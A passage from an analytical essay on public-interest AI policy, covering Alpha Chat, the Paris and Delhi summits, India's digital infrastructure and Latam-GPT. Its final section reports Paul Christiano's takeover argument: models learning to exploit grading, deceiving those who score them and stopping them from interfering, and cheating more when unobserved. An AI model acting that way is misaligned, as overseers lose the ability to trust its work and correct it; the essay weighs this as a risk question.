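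The main product so far is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that Current AI and its collaborators assembled from open-source parts in seven weeks. It is designed not to pass as a person or keep people talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent, and lets them delete all their data with one click. These features address Dhar's complaint that companies design products to keep people on a platform. A second version, Alpha v0.2, came out in the autumn, and AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* promised that it would give more control over language and data.

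Alpha Chat runs on Apertus, a multilingual model built by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. They have published its weights, training data and methods, so outsiders can examine how it was made. Its future also does not depend on a company's willingness to keep releasing models. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, the Swiss programme behind it awarded 8.5 million chip-hours in a single round of large projects. That is about three times what DeepSeek reported for V3's final run, though the chips differ and several projects shared the hours. A rich country of nine million people can evidently afford serious public compute. Malawi cannot afford computing on that scale, but it can use what the Swiss publish.

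Alpha Chat is good evidence that a small organisation can build a working product quickly. It is less clear whether people will choose it over a commercial chatbot. EPFL gives no user numbers and does not compare Alpha Chat's answers with those of other systems. It says Current AI picked Apertus for its openness, provenance, governance and languages. Bdeir seems well aware of the difficulty. She says openness will not sell on its safety benefits alone, and that for now it appeals to governments mainly because it makes them less dependent on American companies.

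### Did Paris leave corporate power alone?

The leaders of the AI Now Institute, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, attended the summit as delegates and supported the French attempt to build public-interest AI. They expected it to fail unless governments also dealt with the market power of a few companies, which own the infrastructure and the routes to customers and so can take most of the value from whatever others build on top. They thought talk of a global race makes this worse, because governments come to see the companies as national champions and settle the terms with them in private.

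DeepSeek's release illustrates their point. Microsoft offered R1 on its cloud within days, so some of the money from a free Chinese model went to one of the companies it was supposed to threaten. After the release, Brookings made the related argument that the benefits of cheap AI depend on stopping dominant companies from absorbing new competitors. Dhar's article does not discuss competition law.

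Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin and spoke on the summit's public-interest panel, went further. She argues in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* that such projects mostly give public bodies resources to copy what companies do, apply AI to social problems, or feed existing models better data. All of them assume that the public needs more AI. A representative health dataset may improve a model but still mainly enrich the model's owner, and a more accurate model may just make surveillance more accurate. She would rather fund independent audits, investigative journalism, records of what governments buy, unions and legal action.

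This directly challenges Dhar's remedy, though not his account of who holds power. I find Birhane persuasive about large models but much less so about flood warnings, because a village that gets five minutes' notice needs a better forecast, which an audit can't supply. Their views are also closer than her rhetoric suggests. She wants someone to collect public data with little commercial value, such as pollution levels, much as Dhar does with surface water. She also praises the worker-owned model of Karya, which his foundation funds.

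Some of the people who welcomed Current AI also had concerns about it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* that much would depend on who sat on its board, since its funders would have different priorities. Nyalleng Moorosi, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, pointed out that "public AI" may still run on a private company's cloud, under a contract that leaves the ownership of public data unclear. Google is one of the core partners, so these concerns are reasonable, and Dhar's foundation is in a position to press for answers.

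### Did it neglect the worst risks?

Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, had nearly the opposite complaint. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), he was glad that America and Britain had not signed the Paris text. The text dropped the warnings about deliberate misuse and AI systems escaping human control that had been in the Bletchley declaration, which France had supported. The organisers also left the *International AI Safety Report*, a 298-page review by about 100 experts, to a side event.

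He argues that only governments can set common limits on releasing dangerous models, because a company that holds one back may lose customers to a company that doesn't. He thinks governments should meet to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards and how to test for it. Earlier summits had produced voluntary promises, but the Paris summit produced no new ones, and hardly anyone seemed to mind that Mistral, France's leading AI company, had not published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. According to CSIS, Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

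Wildeford called Current AI "clearly a good thing", welcomed French investment and did not object to spreading AI capacity. But his criticism does bear on Dhar's hope of leaving "fear-driven debates" behind. Dhar's own article had answered the misuse objection by promising security standards, safety tests and liability rules, which a summit that avoided the subject was unlikely to produce. Computer Weekly reported that the European Union soon afterwards dropped its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to seek redress.

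## Late 2025 to 2026: India's example and the call for new institutions

In the months before the February 2026 AI summit in Delhi, the next after Paris, Dhar held up India as a model for other countries. His case depends on treating AI as *civic infrastructure*, an idea he explains most fully in an interview with Imminent, the research centre of a translation company. He says people usually call AI a product, which leaves the courts to deal with its harms and the market with its inefficiencies. People take for granted that water systems should answer to the public and that electrical systems should meet safety standards, and he thinks they would expect the same of AI if they saw it as infrastructure.

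Dhar admits that this is uncomfortable. Governments would need staff who understand the technology, and companies would have to accept something like zoning laws or environmental regulation, which could cost them money. He also says civic infrastructure need not be the only model.

The comparison works best when people cannot choose their supplier. A town has one set of water pipes, so an unhappy household can't switch, and somebody has to regulate the price and quality. A family is in the same position when a welfare office uses software to decide who gets food assistance, one of Dhar's examples. The comparison is weaker for chatbots, because users can switch between them. It also doesn't settle who should own AI, since in many countries private companies run power grids under public rules.

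Dhar told Jeelani in February 2026 that AI in India has to be "an invisible infrastructure", and that it doesn't matter to people whether AI runs a service as long as the service works. This fits badly with his TIME essay four months later, in which he wanted people to have a right to know when a model had been used to judge them. Invisible AI seems fine for scheduling water pumps but not for refusing someone a loan.

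### What India's payment system can teach

Dhar compared three national approaches to AI for Context in 2025. He said that private companies lead and commercialise AI in America, while in China the government comes first. India, in his account, is building open-source models and an ecosystem on which many organisations can build their own products.

These categories are rough. DeepSeek is Chinese but private, and it gave its models away. The Indian approach can evidently accommodate much of the American one. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Delhi summit also brought India more than $200 billion of investment announcements, the largest of them from the conglomerates Reliance and Adani.

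Dhar's evidence is India's digital public infrastructure. In the World Economic Forum's *What the world can learn from India’s inclusive AI journey*, published in September 2025, he wrote that the identity system Aadhaar serves more than 1.4 billion people and that the payment system UPI handled nearly 17 billion transactions in January 2025. He credits them with helping to raise the share of Indians who are financially included from 53 percent in 2014 to 80 percent in 2024. (The government also ran a huge campaign to open free bank accounts in those years, so the two systems don't deserve all the credit.)

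UPI supports his argument because it separates the shared part from the competitive part. Every bank and app follows the same rules, so a customer of one bank can use another company's app to pay a shopkeeper who banks somewhere else. A start-up can write a new app without building a payment network. In Dhar's version for AI, the shared part would be datasets, compute and safety tools. But shared infrastructure doesn't guarantee a competitive market. Two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle most UPI payments.

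AI is also more expensive to share. A payment changes the balances of two accounts, whereas a language model does roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, an exchange of 1,000 tokens takes about

2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations.

If Indians had one such exchange for each of the 17 billion UPI payments they make a month, they would keep about 2,200 chips constantly busy, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Peak demand and inefficiency might bring the number closer to 10,000. India's national AI mission was assembling more than 38,000 chips for public use, so a shortage of chips is a weaker objection for India than it first appears, at least for short questions. AI agents that work for hours would need far more computing power.

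Keeping the system current is harder. The rules behind UPI date from 2016 and still work, but a language model from 2024 is already well behind, and someone has to pay for its replacement. Many of these costs don't shrink with the population. Malawi needs fewer chips than India, but a good dataset in Chichewa costs about as much to collect as one in an Indian language, and India has about 65 times as many people to share the cost. India also has more bargaining power with suppliers than Malawi does.

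India does not yet give people a say in the design of nearby data centres, as Dhar would with a road. Singh and colleagues found that developers can build a data centre without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and that the government's efficiency guidelines carry no penalties. Most of the centres are in five of the country's most water-scarce cities, and total capacity may grow sixfold between 2025 and 2030.

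### Latam-GPT

Dhar's other example was Chile. He told Context that its government, with regional partners, had "recently deployed" the first open-source large language model in Spanish. He was describing Latam-GPT, which President Gabriel Boric did not launch until 10 February 2026, according to Rivero's *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (2026). Dhar may have relied on the published schedule, which put the first version's release in September 2025 (Latin America Reports, *Latam GPT*).

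Latam-GPT may be the first large model that Latin American institutions built together for their own region, but it was not the first open model to handle Spanish. *Advancing Equitable AI* (2025) notes that BLOOM, which an international group of researchers released in 2022, was trained on 46 languages, including Spanish and Portuguese. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) was already ranking models on varieties of Spanish seven months before Latam-GPT's launch in Chile.

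Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, led the work, with more than 200 collaborators in 15 countries. They took Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, and trained it further on about 297 billion tokens, many of them from Latin American sources. According to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Meta's licence still applies and the training dataset will be available "soon". "Open-weight" is therefore a more accurate description than "open-source".

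By the usual rule of thumb, the extra training took 6 × 70 billion × 297 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 87,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour that is about $170,000, which fits the project's initial funding of about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from a regional development bank. The cost was low because Meta had already paid to train the original model on about 50 times as much text. This supports Dhar's claim that a region can build what it needs with modest compute, though the next version will again need to start from a company's model.

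Latam-GPT also depends on a company for computing. It runs on Microsoft's cloud, although a Chilean university has spent $10 million on a supercomputing centre, and in October 2026 Microsoft agreed to give CENIA $250,000 in credits, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). The credits last until February 2027. Sharing machines across the region would mostly mean borrowing from Brazil, which has about nine-tenths of Latin America's AI computing power, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026).

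Latam-GPT is a base for developers to build on, not a public chatbot. Eight months after the launch, CENIA and Microsoft were still planning case studies in education, health and public services. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, has a sensible reason for wanting such a base. He says that a foreign model asked for an example to use in a Latin American classroom will probably give one about George Washington.

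Some evidence supports the bias he describes. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested models on questions about local culture, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 81.5 on Latin American questions in Spanish and 88.0 on questions about Spain. The two sets of questions differ, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty. It is unclear whether regional training fixes the problem. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, did no better than mid-sized general models, and the comparison lists Latam-GPT without any scores.

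Rivero expects Latam-GPT's main benefit to be trained people and research networks, because large companies can cheaply adapt their own models to the region. He also recalls the fibre-optic network that South American governments announced in 2009 and never built. He thinks the fair comparison is with a region that only consumes foreign AI, and by that standard Latam-GPT has already achieved something.

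### The compute session in Delhi

On 20 February 2026 Dhar joined a panel on public-interest AI at the Delhi summit. Saurabh Garg, the senior official at India's statistics ministry, launched a working report there, *Opening Up Computational Resources for New AI Futures*. The session looked at how early funding, new institutions and cooperation between developing countries could make advanced compute affordable, according to *AI Resources Must Be Directed Towards Clearly Defined Public-Interest Outcomes*, a release from NeGD, the Indian government's digital agency. The consultancy Kalpa Impact worked on the report with the summit's group on sharing AI resources, and readers could comment until 31 March.

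Garg's group also proposed a voluntary platform called Maitri, the Hindi word for friendship, on which countries could share compute, datasets and models. Garg said most countries wanted agency in AI as well as access to it, a distinction close to Dhar's.

Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) records Dhar criticising the summit's two most fashionable words, "sovereignty" and "diffusion". He said "sovereignty" encourages governments to believe that owning silicon will somehow improve lives. "Diffusion" reminded him of trickle-down economics, because it assumes that if a few companies build enough capacity, everyone else will eventually benefit. He had been with the prime minister and technology executives the day before, and said the conversation sometimes stalled when he asked who would gain from a new data centre.

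He also doubted that countries short of electricity should use it for AI. Ten years ago, he said, no development leader offered an extra gigawatt would have spent it on computation of uncertain value. He proposes interdependence as an alternative to dependence on American companies, with countries exchanging computing time for useful products and expertise. He acknowledged that critics call this naive. Shortly before the summit, though, he had told Jeelani that philanthropy was helping to build local compute with Amrita University in India. A university cluster with researchers waiting to use it is easier to justify than a data centre announced in a press release, but Dhar did not say how he would decide which projects are justified.

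Dhar thinks markets alone will not widen access to AI capacity, and neither will telling front-line nonprofits that they are "supposed to be the builders". He usefully refines his earlier emphasis on nonprofits by calling for intermediaries, and named Kalpa Impact as an example. Such a body would help a community define its problem, find the compute and data, settle who controls the data, and get the finished tool to the people who need it. Dhar suggested asking which institutions to build "in the next 12 months". He did not give a budget or say who would choose their leaders, and an intermediary that depends on grants may listen to its donors more than to villages.

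Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, worried that countries would get data centres and then leave them idle because they lacked data in their own languages and models suited to local needs. He wanted more money for the volunteers who maintain obscure but essential open-source software. He was also disappointed by data trusts, which the UN advisory body had recommended. He had not seen one work at the scale he wanted.

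Shikoh Gitau, who runs the Kenyan technology company Qhala, asked governments to decide what chips are for before buying them. She said that when she worked for the African Development Bank, it would buy computers and find three years later that nobody had ever switched them on. Nigeria ranked first in her index of demand for compute but faced problems with readiness, which depends on things like power and skilled staff.

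Gitau also put Africa's needs for training and research at 2.5 million chip-hours a year, and said that the continent had about 5 percent of that. One chip running all year supplies 8,760 hours, so about 285 chips would meet the whole need. India was assembling more than 130 times as many. Yet Gitau also said that Burundi alone might need 50 megawatts, enough for perhaps 35,000 chips. The chip-hour figure presumably covers researchers and leaves out services that millions of people use every day. If so, a single donor could meet the research need fairly soon, and the lack of uses and staff that Gitau described would be the harder problem.

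Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance called compute "a bit overrated" and thought the skills gap might be what holds Asia back. He suggested that charities and start-ups combine their orders to get better prices from cloud companies. He rejected sharing machines between India and Indonesia, partly because of a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds. Such a delay matters for controlling a robot, but hardly matters for training a model or answering a farmer's question. His other objection, that laws often require data to stay in the country, is more serious.

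These objections mostly support Dhar's view that hardware is not enough, but they cast doubt on his timetable. Although a government can order chips within 12 months, training enough people to use them well takes years.

### What has been built since

India has mainly added chips. Its Press Information Bureau describes an expansion from 38,000 to more than 58,000, and at the summit the government announced a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. The summit also produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which keeps the word Dhar disliked. Twenty-five countries and international organisations endorsed it, but the charter is voluntary.

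The Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of AI projects that have already helped people, comes closer to what Gitau wanted. Each entry lists the money, staff and technology a project needed, so that another country can judge whether to copy it. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that African courts are now testing. Singh and colleagues, whose organisation contributed to the Commons, say it needs permanent funding and should also include failures. Including failures would make it much more useful, because a ministry deciding whether to buy a system learns little from successes alone.

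The Rockefeller Foundation and the African technology company Cassava have an arrangement to subsidise compute for organisations working in Africa, including Digital Green. The panel discussed this kind of support, though the arrangement may have started before the session. No new institution is known to have resulted from the session, and about eleven weeks of Dhar's 12 months remain.

### Exclusion in ten years or takeover in three?

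Dhar wants these institutions partly because his greatest fear is that within ten years millions of people will feel "fully kicked out of a social contract" that has not worked for them for decades. He said on Investec's podcast *Reclaiming the future from the algorithm* that this worries him, not an AI that decides in 100 years that humans are bad. He told Jeelani that a society can use AI to double output with the same workers or to produce the same output with half of them, and that the pursuit of short-term profit in markets will lead to the second.

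Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, has a very different timetable. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

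People who share this fear argue that developers can reward only what they can measure. They expect that as tasks get harder to check, training will more often reward work that looks good but isn't. They think a sufficiently capable system might then deceive the people who score it, or stop them from interfering, because that is the surest way to keep its scores high. It could do this without deciding that humans are bad, so Dhar's 100-year example misses Christiano's argument. Dhar's confidence in the ranking rests mostly on the date. If Christiano is right about the timing, takeover could come before the exclusion Dhar fears, and within the five years Dhar gives society to get AI right.

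Some evidence would help show how much weight each danger deserves. Christiano's case would be stronger if more capable models cheated more when they believed nobody was checking, or if developers planted faults in models and their own auditors failed to find them. It would be weaker if cheating kept falling in tests that the models could not recognise as tests. Three years without a serious incident would count only somewhat against him, because a high risk is not a certainty. For Dhar, the useful evidence is whether workers who lose jobs to AI find comparable ones, and whether they do so more often in countries with strong public institutions. Evidence that these workers fare badly would not make an AI takeover any less likely, so both men could be right.

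The ranking still affects what governments should do first. Someone who expects an AI takeover within three years would spend money and political effort on testing the most powerful models and slowing their development, and would worry less about who has compute in Malawi. Dhar's idea of civic infrastructure could accommodate these safety measures, since a regulator can refuse to connect an unsafe power station to the grid. He already supports outside review of frontier models, though he has focused much more on who benefits from AI than on when developers should stop.

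In November 2026, Dhar joined Nicol Turner Lee on Brookings' TechTank podcast to discuss an inclusive AI future and how to fund "AI for all".
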